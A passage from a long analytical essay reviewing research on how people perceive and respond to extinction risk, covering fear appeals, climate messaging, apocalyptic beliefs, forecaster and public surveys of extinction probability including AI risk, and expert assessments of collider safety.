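The evidence about reluctant people weighs against Martin's view. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, argued that people doubt a problem when they dislike its proposed remedy. In the main experiment, described in Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, followed by a proposed policy. When the policy was a carbon tax or another form of regulation, 22% of Republicans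 thought temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% when the policy relied on the free market, for example on new green technology. The policy made no difference to Democrats' answers. But in an experiment on crime, when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws, supporters of gun control played down how often violent break-ins happen.

The gap between 22% and 55% is large, but the estimate is imprecise. Each experiment had between 120 and 188 participants, including both parties. If about 30 Republicans read each version, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 56 percentage points. The gap could also arise even if Republicans don't want the forecast to be false, because those who see it next to a carbon tax may guess that it comes from political opponents and trust it less.

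If solution aversion applies to extinction, people who dislike the remedy should think the danger smaller. Those who would hate to give up nuclear weapons, or to slow a technology they admire, should doubt that either could kill everyone, which excuses them from acting because they see nothing to prevent. Martin's passive listener thinks the danger is as great as it could be, and has a different excuse, that nothing can prevent it. Campbell and Kay could detect only the first excuse in their climate experiment, because they asked how much the temperature would rise and not whether the policy would work.

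Which excuse people choose for not acting may depend on how strong the evidence of danger is. In 1982 it was hard to deny that the superpowers had thousands of nuclear weapons, so someone reluctant to act might have found it easier to call the situation hopeless. A danger from a technology that nobody has built is easier to deny.

To test this directly, researchers could have participants read the same account of nuclear war and ask a random half to give up an evening for a disarmament campaign. All participants would then estimate the chance of war, the number of deaths and the chance that campaigning helps. If Martin is right, those asked to campaign should estimate more deaths than the others and have less confidence in campaigning. If solution aversion is at work, they should estimate less danger. If they differed only in having less confidence in campaigning, they would be making excuses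 without exaggerating the danger.

### Frightening people about their health

Whether alarm changes behaviour is a much older research question. Martin cited experiments in which strong warnings, about smoking for example, worked less well than weaker ones. In the best-known early experiment of this kind, in 1953, the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students one of three lectures on dental hygiene. A week later, the mildest lecture had improved the students' habits the most, and the most frightening, which showed pictures of diseased mouths, had barely improved them.

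Most later experiments found the opposite. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on fear appeals, which are messages meant to persuade people by describing the harm they will suffer if they ignore the advice. The messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person past about 11% of the comparison group. The effect was about twice as large when the messages included statements that people could carry out the recommended action and that it would help. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

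An earlier analysis by Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok found less support for using fear to persuade people. They included only the handful of experiments that varied both the threat and people's confidence in the remedy, and measured behaviour rather than intentions. In those experiments, a greater threat changed behaviour only when people were confident that they could do something effective about it. This fits a theory that the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992, which says that frightened people who see a good response try to control the danger, while those who see none try to control their fear, for example by denying the danger or avoiding the subject.

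The two analyses disagree about whether fear does any good without a remedy. Neither gives much support to Martin's advice to describe dangers more mildly, but both support his advice to tell people what they can do. Pittock, his critic on nuclear winter, also thought people need both threat and hope. Witte's theory only partly supports Martin, because people who control their fear by denying the danger would lower their estimates instead of raising them.

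Campaigns against extinction have more trouble offering a convincing remedy than health campaigns do, because they usually can't honestly tell people that their own action will make a large difference. A smoker who quits gets most of the benefit and doesn't need anyone else's help. A person who joins a march against nuclear weapons changes the chance of war by an amount too small to notice, and gets the same protection as the people who stayed at home.

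The peace movement's history is a rough check. In June 1982, the year Schell's book was published, around a million people gathered in New York to protest against nuclear weapons. The movement had a simple demand, that both superpowers freeze their arsenals. Extreme claims evidently did not stop it from forming, but they may not have caused the protest either. Martin believed that extreme accounts of disaster make people apathetic, and suggested that governments may have left them uncorrected for that reason. He observed that when officials promoted civil defence or spoke of fighting a limited nuclear war, which made the war sound survivable, they stirred up "a hornet's nest of citizen concern and opposition". People may have been alarmed more by the sense that their leaders were willing to fight than by the number of expected deaths.

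### Dire messages about the climate

Climate change is a closer comparison than smoking because, as with extinction risk, one person's effort makes almost no difference. Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, argued that frightening messages about global warming can backfire among people who believe the world is basically just. Such people find it hard to accept that innocent children will suffer for what others have done, so they doubt the science.

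In the first of two experiments, 97 students at Berkeley stated how just they thought the world was, and later read an article about global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Strong believers in a just world became more sceptical after the hopeless ending and less sceptical after the hopeful one. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes the second experiment, in which 45 people unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail" or sentences with the opposite message. Those led to see the world as just were more sceptical after a dire message and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

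In the first experiment, both versions of the article described a serious problem and differed in what they said about solutions, so the experiment cannot show that a milder problem would have been more persuasive. Both experiments were also very small. With 45 people in two groups, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which is very large for a short message. The original researchers later reconsidered the finding with two colleagues. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) called the original studies underpowered and proposed to repeat them with 6,860 people.

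Typical effects are far smaller than 0.85. Dent, Benedict and colleagues (2021) combined 396 results from 76 American experiments on climate messages of every kind. On average, a message shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, and it shifted support for policies only about half as much as it shifted belief in climate change. So even messages that change people's beliefs may do little to change their support for policies.

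In an experiment published in 2024, a team led by the psychologist Madalina Vlasceanu tested 11 approaches on about 59,000 people in 63 countries and measured several kinds of response to each. The approach that provoked negative emotions with bleak information about climate change most increased people's willingness to share information on social media, by about 12%. Other approaches did more to increase belief and policy support. The team also gave people a dull task that paid for real trees to be planted if they kept at it. None of the 11 approaches increased their effort, and several reduced it, perhaps partly because people had already spent time on the message.

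Alarm thus seems good at producing the easiest response, which is to pass the alarm on. That would mislead a campaigner who judges a message by how far it spreads. A frightening claim could circulate widely and help start the kind of cascade that both Martin's critics and his allies would recognise, without changing what anyone does.

More recent experiments have focused on whether people feel they can help. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, say that one of the main psychological barriers to acting is the belief that one's actions have no impact. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, tested 17 ways of encouraging 31,324 Americans to support climate action publicly, politically or financially. The most consistently effective one stressed that people can achieve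 something together and that taking part feels good, and it raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. This is good evidence for offering hope, but it doesn't count against alarm, because a person can be told both that a danger is enormous and that collective action would reduce it.

### People who already expect the end

In *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) studied people who already believe the world is ending. Such beliefs can last for years, unlike a message that lasts a few minutes. After six pilot studies, they surveyed 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. About a third thought the world would end within their lifetime.

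The survey measured five dimensions of belief:

- how soon the end will come
- whether humans will cause it
- whether God or another supernatural force will cause it
- how much influence the person has over it
- whether it will ultimately be good or bad

Each participant then considered one of five kinds of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological) and said how severe it was, how much of it they could tolerate, and whether they would support extreme measures against it. The measures included spending a massive part of the national budget on the problem and imposing martial law.

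People who thought the end was near and that humans would cause it saw the risks as greater and were more supportive of extreme action, while people who thought God would cause it were less supportive. According to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, those who felt some personal control over the end were also more willing to accept dramatic government measures. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the pattern held after the researchers controlled for conservatism, neuroticism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism.

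People who expected the end soon wanted more done about it, which suggests that believing the worst does not usually serve as an excuse for inaction. The exception is belief in a divine cause, which most closely resembles Martin's inaction because voting and protest cannot change God's plan. But *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* describes research on end-times belief and climate attitudes as mixed, and cites young evangelicals for whom the apocalypse meant possible renewal rather than simple destruction.

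People who thought the end of the world would be a good thing tolerated more risk but also supported more extreme action against it, which is hard to explain. Matthew Billet, the lead author, suggested to DW that people who expect a utopia afterwards, and expect to help bring it about, can bear threats that distress others. His suggestion explains their tolerance of risk better than their support for action.

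The survey cannot show whether the belief that the end is near came before or after the support for drastic measures. People who already favour such measures may come to believe the end is near because that belief justifies the measures, as with Martin's campaigner. Agreeing in a questionnaire that the government should spend more also takes no effort. And "the end of the world" can mean Judgement Day, so many of these respondents may not have been thinking about extinction as a physical event.

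The same person can also feel both alarm and resignation. *Many fear the worst for humanity*, from the University of Wollongong, discusses a survey of Americans, Britons, Canadians and Australians in which almost 80% agreed that people need to transform their worldview and way of life to create a better future. About half agreed that the future looks so grim that they have to focus on looking after themselves and those they love, so more than a quarter must have agreed with both. Many people may be ready to respond either way, depending on what others ask of them, though Martin wrote as if some people were roused and others paralysed.

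### The paradox of doom

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue on economic grounds that people who acknowledge a higher extinction risk will rationally care less about the future and so invest less in preventing extinction. Their conclusion is much like Martin's, but it does not depend on self-deception.

The argument starts from the familiar idea that people prefer benefits now partly because they may not live to enjoy them later. Suppose that each year everyone has a chance *m* of dying and humanity has a chance *M* of going extinct. A purely selfish person multiplies the value of a benefit by (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*) for each year of waiting, and doesn't care which of the two risks is larger. Someone who values their descendants' lives as much as their own can ignore *m* if the population is stable, because somebody in the family will be there to benefit unless humanity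 goes extinct. Their multiplier is therefore 1 − *M*.

Growiec and Prettner also consider a "selfish gene" version, in which a child counts for less than its parent because it carries only about half of the parent's genes. Individual death then matters somewhat even in a stable population. The extinction risk counts in full in every version.

For example, suppose people already discount the future by 2% a year for other reasons, so that a benefit 50 years away keeps 37% of its value. If they come to believe that the risk of extinction is 1% a year, they will think there is only a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that anyone will be around to receive the benefit. Its value to them falls to 22% (61% of 37%), so a sea wall or research programme that was just worth paying for would no longer be worth the money.

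A yearly risk of 1% is very high, though, since it adds up to 63% over a century. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), the median estimate among Americans was about 5% for this century, or less than 0.07% a year. At that rate the benefit would fall from 37% of its value to 36%.

People's ordinary impatience may also outweigh the effect. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by an average of 33% a year, against about 5% in models of whole economies. At 33%, a benefit 50 years away is worth less than a millionth of the same benefit today, so someone who actually discounted at that rate would ignore the distant future whatever they believed about extinction.

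The bigger problem is that nobody in the model can do anything about *M*. Growiec and Prettner work out how a fixed extinction risk affects the value of future consumption, and then apply the result to spending on prevention. But a sea wall is worth less if humanity may not survive, whereas prevention makes survival more likely. The difference can reverse the conclusion. Suppose each year of humanity's survival is worth the same amount, people discount by 2% a year, and a measure would lower the extinction risk permanently. Counting in years of present value, the future is worth 1 ÷ (2% + *M*), which gives the following gains:

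| Yearly extinction risk | Value of the future | Gain from halving the risk | Gain from cutting the risk by 0.05 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 47.6 years | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1% | 33.3 years | 6.7 years | 0.6 years |

If the risk is the higher figure, halving it is nearly six times as valuable, but cutting it by a fixed small amount is only half as valuable. The paradox therefore holds for measures that remove one minor cause of extinction among many, such as deflecting a particular asteroid, but not for measures that block a fixed share of the danger, such as a safeguard that would stop half of all false alarms from starting a war. Under these assumptions, the gain from halving the risk increases as the risk rises to about 2.8% a year, a level that would give humanity only a 6% chance of lasting a century.

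Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe would lower the extinction risk, which they might support because they could then revise their estimate of the risk back down. But this exception covers nearly every case that matters, since nobody would pay for prevention without thinking it had some chance of working. That reduces the paradox to a bias towards speed. If humanity may not survive 50 years, a treaty that takes effect next year looks better than a slow reform of institutions, even if the reform would eventually do more good.

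Some evidence suggests that fear of catastrophe makes people less willing to save. In 1990, the economist Joel Slemrod compared industrialised countries and found that people saved less where more of them expected a world war. But countries differ in many other ways that affect saving, and people may save less because a war could destroy their savings, even if they expect to survive it. Saving is also a poor measure of whether people try to prevent a catastrophe. Someone who expects a war within ten years might stop paying into a pension and give the money to a disarmament campaign. Consistent with this, respondents to Billet and colleagues' survey who expected the end soonest expressed some of the strongest support for drastic action now.

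## Whether people's estimates are too high or too low

Saying that people overestimate or underestimate the risk of human extinction assumes that they have some view of how likely it is. In surveys by several research teams over the past few years, members of the public, specialists and skilled forecasters have typically put the chance between 1% and 15% over the next century or so. But when one team changed the way it asked, the typical answer fell by a factor of several hundred thousand.

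### What the public says

In surveys by Coleman and colleagues, the median American put the chance of human extinction in the next 100 years at 5%, both in July 2022 and in March 2024. In China, where they asked about "this century" in February 2023, the median was 15%. They compared only 143 Chinese with 185 Americans, so the difference could easily be due to chance. They had expected a lower figure in China, because people in collectivist societies may worry less about technology and tend to be more optimistic about the future. About three-quarters of respondents in each survey put the risk at 1% or more.

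The mean answers were much higher, at 20% and 15% in the two American surveys and 23% in the Chinese one, because a minority gave very high figures. A journalist could report from the 2022 survey that Americans put the chance of extinction at 5% or at 20%, depending on which average the journalist chose.

In a 2009 study by Bruce Tonn, only 3.1% of participants gave a time frame of 100 years or less for human extinction. This does not necessarily contradict the results above, because someone can think that extinction will most likely come thousands of years from now, or never, and still see a 5% chance of it this century. How a survey describes the event also matters. People in Billet and colleagues' survey who expected the end of the world may have meant Judgement Day, whereas Coleman and colleagues specified in 2024 that "no human being will ever live anymore".

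### Why people don't make it the top priority

People's median estimate of 5% doesn't fit the idea that societies do so little about extinction because people think it is too improbable to worry about. With about 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of everyone dying amounts to 400 million expected deaths.

Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to be the highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. Most people (71% of Americans and 64% of Chinese) set this threshold above their own estimate of the risk. People may therefore give extinction little priority because they think the risk is too low to justify a drastic response. If so, lowering their threshold should make them give extinction more priority, and lowering their estimate of the risk should make them give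 it less.

One experiment, with 1,000 Americans, lowered how likely extinction had to be before people would make preventing it the top priority. Half of the participants first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, which the researchers hoped would make them notice how much larger extinction is. Someone who multiplies probability by deaths, and would put the city first at a 10% risk, should put extinction first at a risk of about 1 in 80,000. These participants' median threshold for extinction was far higher than that, at 9.5%, but it was lower than the 20% among those who hadn't considered the city. All participants then divided priority between preventing extinction and five current issues, such as healthcare and education, on a scale from −3 (strongly favouring the current issue) to +3 (strongly favouring extinction prevention).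 The average was 0.64 for people who had considered the city and 0.54 for the others, which is not a significant difference.

The other experiment, with 568 Americans, taught half of the participants to calculate expected value by multiplying how likely an outcome is by how much it matters. The 10-to-15-minute lesson included examples such as a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands. In the trained group, 85% got at least two of the three practice problems right, and the researchers then told the trained group to use the method in the rest of the survey. The researchers expected the training to lower the threshold, but the median was similar in both groups (20% with training and 22% without). The training did lower the median estimate of the risk, from 12% to 5%. Priorities were again almost the same in both groups, with averages of −0.69 and −0.68.

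The experiments therefore count against both versions of the simple explanation. People don't say that extinction is very improbable, and cutting their estimates by more than half didn't make them give it less priority. The samples were large enough that a shift in priority of more than about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale is unlikely, though a smaller one is possible.

The way researchers asked about priorities seems to have mattered more than either intervention. The untrained group in the second experiment favoured current issues, at −0.68, while those in the first experiment who had not considered the city favoured preventing extinction, at 0.54. Participants in the first experiment answered just after imagining a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, which may explain the difference, although the samples also differed. A similar gap appeared elsewhere. In the 2022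 survey, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority, but when the 2024 sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

People may also doubt that much can be done. In the 2022 survey, 92% thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but respondents were not asked by how much. If a huge programme would lower the risk only from 5% to 4.99%, a person might reasonably prefer to build hospitals. Coleman and colleagues mention this possibility and suggest that people may also care more about relieving suffering now than about protecting the future.

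### How bad people think extinction would be

That preference concerns the value of the future, not the probability of extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to test whether people see extinction as uniquely bad. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the first two outcomes or the last two differed more in badness.

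Someone who counts the dead should say that the difference between no catastrophe and 80% is greater, because it is about 6.4 billion deaths, compared with a further 1.6 billion to reach 100%. Someone who cares most about humanity's future should say that the difference between 80% and 100% is greater, because humanity could recover from one of these catastrophes but not the other. Only 23% of the British participants gave the second answer. Other groups saw different versions of the question, and Schubert and colleagues repeated the study in the United States:

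| Version of the question | British participants who found extinction uniquely bad | American participants who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity, if it survives, has a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

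All the increases were statistically significant except the one for sterilisation in the United States. In the original version, people seem to have focused on the victims and given little thought to what would happen afterwards. Without a prompt, most participants seemed to treat extinction as a larger disaster of the same kind, contrary to Yudkowsky's suggestion that people think about it differently from smaller disasters.

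Some of the disagreement between campaigners and the public may therefore be about values. Schubert and colleagues gave the original version to 31 people who had made reducing existential risk their most important cause. Of the 28 who ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 (86%) found extinction uniquely bad. They may have joined the cause because of that judgment or learned it from others in the movement.

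Values can't fully explain why people set the threshold for making preventing extinction the top priority as high as 30%. Even counting only people alive today, a 5% risk of extinction means 400 million expected deaths. One short reminder also doubled the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, so many of them probably didn't have a settled view before the researchers asked.

### Specialists and superforecasters

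People who know more, or who are practised at forecasting, might give more reliable estimates. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 specialists and superforecasters. The specialists worked on artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons, disease or climate change, and the superforecasters had a record of accurate predictions over short periods. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

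The groups also estimated the chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of the world's population within five years. The specialists said 20% and the superforecasters said 9%. Dividing each group's estimate for extinction by its estimate for such a catastrophe suggests that the specialists expected about 30% of these catastrophes to end in extinction, and the superforecasters about 11%. These figures are approximate because medians don't divide exactly. A little over half of the sixfold disagreement is therefore about how severe a catastrophe would be, and the rest is about whether one will happen.

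Individual answers varied much more than the medians suggest. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* points out that some forecasters, most of them superforecasters, gave a risk of exactly zero. The post leaves these zeros out of its averages because nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, but supposes that the forecasters meant "astronomically low".

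The tournament lasted four months and paid prizes for explanations that teammates found useful, but the specialists and superforecasters ended up nearly as far apart as before. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described some of their arguments in episode *#200* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A specialist might cite the risk estimates in Toby Ord's book, and a superforecaster would reply that these were just one philosopher's opinion. In other exchanges, people admitted that they had overlooked an important fact and changed their forecasts.

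Estimates changed most clearly for artificial intelligence. Specialists in that field lowered their median estimate of the chance that it would cause extinction by 2100 from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters lowered theirs from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the specialists' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger warned that news during the tournament might explain the change, and Karger and colleagues concluded that neither group materially changed the other's views.

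Forecasters who rated one risk as high tended to rate the others as high too. Pessimists may expect the worst from everything. Karger suggested that people may instead disagree about how fragile the world is. For example, someone who thinks governments handle emergencies badly has reason to worry about both disease and war. He said that the tournament's data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

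### Trying to find out who is right

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers also asked people to predict what the other participants would say. A separate study of 1,500 members of the public gives some support for this method. Karger and colleagues paid one group for accurate predictions about the near future and another for guessing what superforecasters would predict. The two groups did about equally well, and both did better than people who weren't rewarded for accuracy.

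In the tournament, the people who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), by the economist Matt Clancy, reports that the best fifth of superforecasters by this measure put the chance of extinction at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. For specialists, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy suggests that the best predictors understood their opponents' arguments best, which would be a reason to trust the lower estimates.

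But these figures could also arise without any difference in understanding. People often assume that others think roughly as they do, and someone who thinks the risk is 50% can be further off when guessing others' estimates. If the group's median is 6%, a guess of 0% is only six points off, while a guess of 50% is 44 points off. If the scores were based on percentage points, people with high estimates would tend to score worse even if everyone understood the arguments equally well.

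Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares forecasts with outcomes on 38 of the 172 questions. Specialists forecasting in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule predicting that nothing would change. That rule would also correctly predict humanity's survival every year until extinction, so its past accuracy doesn't show that the risk is low.

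Both groups underestimated progress in artificial intelligence, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. The superforecasters had given this only a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%, so the result favours the specialists by about 3.7 to 1. Three other tests of AI systems also favoured the specialists, and multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to 1. But the tests are far from independent, because they all depend on language models improving faster than people expected. The combined evidence is probably much closer to 3.7 to 1.

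The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, and the specialists' overestimate was larger.

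Someone who correctly predicts how fast AI improves may still be wrong about whether it will kill everyone. In a later project that brought worried and sceptical forecasters together, both sides gave AI about a 90% chance of outperforming people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, yet they disagreed enormously about the danger. In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had close to zero correlation with their views of the long-term risks. More of the questions will have answers in 2030, but so far the results give little reason to prefer either the specialists' 6% or the superforecasters' 1%.

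### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between those of the specialists and the superforecasters.

The institute then asked the same people again in a different way. It gave them ten example probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn baby becoming president of the United States. For each risk, they had to complete the phrase "1 in X". This time the median was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The first figure is 750,000 times smaller than 5%, and the second is 600,000 times smaller than 2%.

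The institute changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell from the survey how much each contributed. The format probably had some effect. Research summarised in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) found that people generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20", though the two are equal. Someone expressing the same mild worry would therefore give a lower probability in the "1 in X" format. Percentages also make tiny risks awkward to write, since 1 in 15 million has to be typed as 0.0000067%. But the format alone seems very unlikely to change an answer 750,000-fold.

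The examples also seem to have affected people's answers. In follow-up work, the institute removed the examples with the lowest probabilities and found that several people chose the lowest number left on the list. Karger suggested that these people may have had little sense of what the numbers meant, or may have chosen the lowest number to say that the risk was very small. If they meant only that the risk was very small, their answers were not really estimates.

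People may have the same trouble with percentages. Karger mentioned an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about whether AI would cause human extinction, then put the chance at about 15%. Many people may use 5% or 10% to mean "unlikely", in which case a survey that takes their numbers literally will make them sound more worried than they are.

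Smaller changes in the questions may have affected Coleman and colleagues' results as well. Their 2024 survey asked about extinction without mentioning any causes, and the median estimate was 5%. The experiment with expected-value training named nuclear war, an asteroid, AI and an engineered pandemic as examples, and the median among untrained participants was 12%. Reading the list could have reminded people of causes they would otherwise have forgotten, but the samples also differed, so the list may not be responsible. The training included examples of unlikely disasters and lowered the estimates, much as the institute's list of rare events did.

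Asking people about extinction risk may change what they think about it. The Forecasting Research Institute argues in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight once someone asks about them. If that is true of extinction, a person could sincerely answer 5% in a survey and live the rest of the year as if there were no risk. The simple explanation of public neglect, that people treat the risk as zero, may therefore still be right. The surveys can't test this, because they make people think about the risk.

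By September 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had not repeated the experiment with specialists or superforecasters. In a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute guessed that the effect would be smaller for them, because most specialists had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. That seems likely, but the effect on the public was so large that a much smaller one would still matter. If the change of method lowered the specialists' answers by a factor a thousandth as large as the public's, their 6% would become about 1 in 12,500.

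### Surveys of AI researchers

Researchers who use probabilities in their work also give inconsistent answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a survey that asked some AI researchers by which year a development would have, say, a 50% chance of happening, and asked others how likely it was to happen within a given number of years. Someone who gives a 50% chance by 2060 when asked one way should give the same chance when asked the other way. But the wording affected every forecast in the survey, so the researchers who ran it averaged the two versions.

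A later edition, from 2023, asked how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Others estimated the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so AI can't be more likely to cause it this way than to cause it at all. The higher median looks like the conjunction fallacy that Tversky and Kahneman found among forecasters.

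Another version of the question added "within the next 100 years" and also got a median of 5%, although the original had no time limit. The researchers who answered may have thought that any such disaster would come within a century, or may not have paid much attention to the time limit. None of these figures is strictly an extinction risk, because they all include outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future.

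Language models can't settle whether people's estimates are too high or too low. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) found that 241 models gave a median answer of 10% to the original question. But he notes that their answers probably reflected what people had written, including published surveys of experts.

### Which answer is closer to the truth

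The public's answers of 5% and 1 in 15 million differ by a factor of 750,000. Whatever the true risk is, at least one of them must therefore be wrong by a factor of about 870 (the square root of 750,000) or more. The larger error is smallest when both answers are off by the same factor, which would put the true risk at about 1 in 17,000.

The lower figure is hard to defend. If the chance of a large nuclear war by 2100 is only 1%, a total extinction risk of 1 in 15 million means that fewer than 1 in 150,000 such wars would cause extinction and that all other dangers add almost nothing. Martin's arguments give good reason to expect survivors, but they don't justify that much confidence.

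The higher figure is harder to judge because humanity's long survival rules out a 5% risk per century from natural causes, but not from new technologies. The experiments give some reason to doubt that the people who said 5% believed it, since many of them abandoned it as soon as they saw a list of rare events. Treating 1 in 15 million as their real belief would be just as wrong. Many people probably don't have a number in mind until a researcher asks for one, so a survey can't show that they overestimate or underestimate the risk.

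Researchers can at least test which ways of asking produce accurate answers about rare events whose frequency is known. On the podcast, Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The correct answer is around 1 in 50,000, so the comparison raised her estimate and made it much more accurate. This is one person's guess, and the institute was still running larger experiments at the time. Even if those succeed, a method that works for lightning and bee stings, which kill a fairly predictable number of people each year, may not work for an event that has never happened.

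## Whether experts' interests distort their warnings and reassurances

Few people can check the physics of a particle collision or the inner workings of an AI system, so most have to rely on experts, who usually have a stake in the field they are judging. A physicist who declares a collider safe may want to use it. A campaigner who calls a technology deadly may depend on donors who agree, and critics have suspected asteroid researchers of something similar. All of them may be sincere, as were the debaters who came to believe the side they had been assigned.

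Pointing to an interest proves little, because almost everyone who knows enough to judge has one, and the same interest can explain opposite statements. An AI company that wants to make money might play down the danger to keep regulators away. It might also play it up, to make its products sound powerful or to bring in rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Better evidence of distortion would be:

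- private documents that contradict public statements
- experts who change their estimates when they change employers, without any new evidence
- equally knowledgeable people who give different estimates depending on whether they have a stake
- mistakes that nearly always favour the people who make them

### How safe is a collider?

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to open a collider called RHIC, which would smash gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. A strangelet with a negative charge might attract ordinary nuclei, convert them and keep growing until it consumed the Earth. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to review the danger, and three theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, wrote a separate assessment.

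Both groups thought a disaster extremely unlikely on theoretical grounds. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes a summary by the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson. A disaster would require strangelets to exist, which was conceivable, and to form fairly stable lumps, which was unlikely. They would also have to be negatively charged, although theory strongly favoured a positive charge, and RHIC would have to be able to make them, which was exceedingly unlikely. But Glashow and Wilson admitted that repeating the word "unlikely" was not enough to calm fears of total disaster. So the reviewers also used evidence from nature to calculate upper limits on the risk, such as the fact that cosmic rays (particles from space) have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it.

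The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), objected to how both groups described those limits. Using its most cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven panel calculated a limit of about 1 in 10,000 for the collider's planned ten years, which it said left "a comfortable margin of error". The CERN theorists' main limit was 1 in 50 million, from which they concluded that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That conclusion doesn't follow, because 500 million years is 50 million ten-year runs, and if each carried the highest risk the limit allowed, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be about 63%.

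Kent also multiplied the limits by the world's population, then about 6 billion. A 1-in-50-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths, and he doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN group, called this multiplication "absurd". His objection is fair if anyone took the 120 deaths as a forecast. The limits show only that a higher risk would probably have left visible traces, and Kent himself stressed that the true risk might be zero. But both groups had originally presented the limits as reassuring enough without the theory, and that claim depends on whether a risk as high as the limit would be acceptable.

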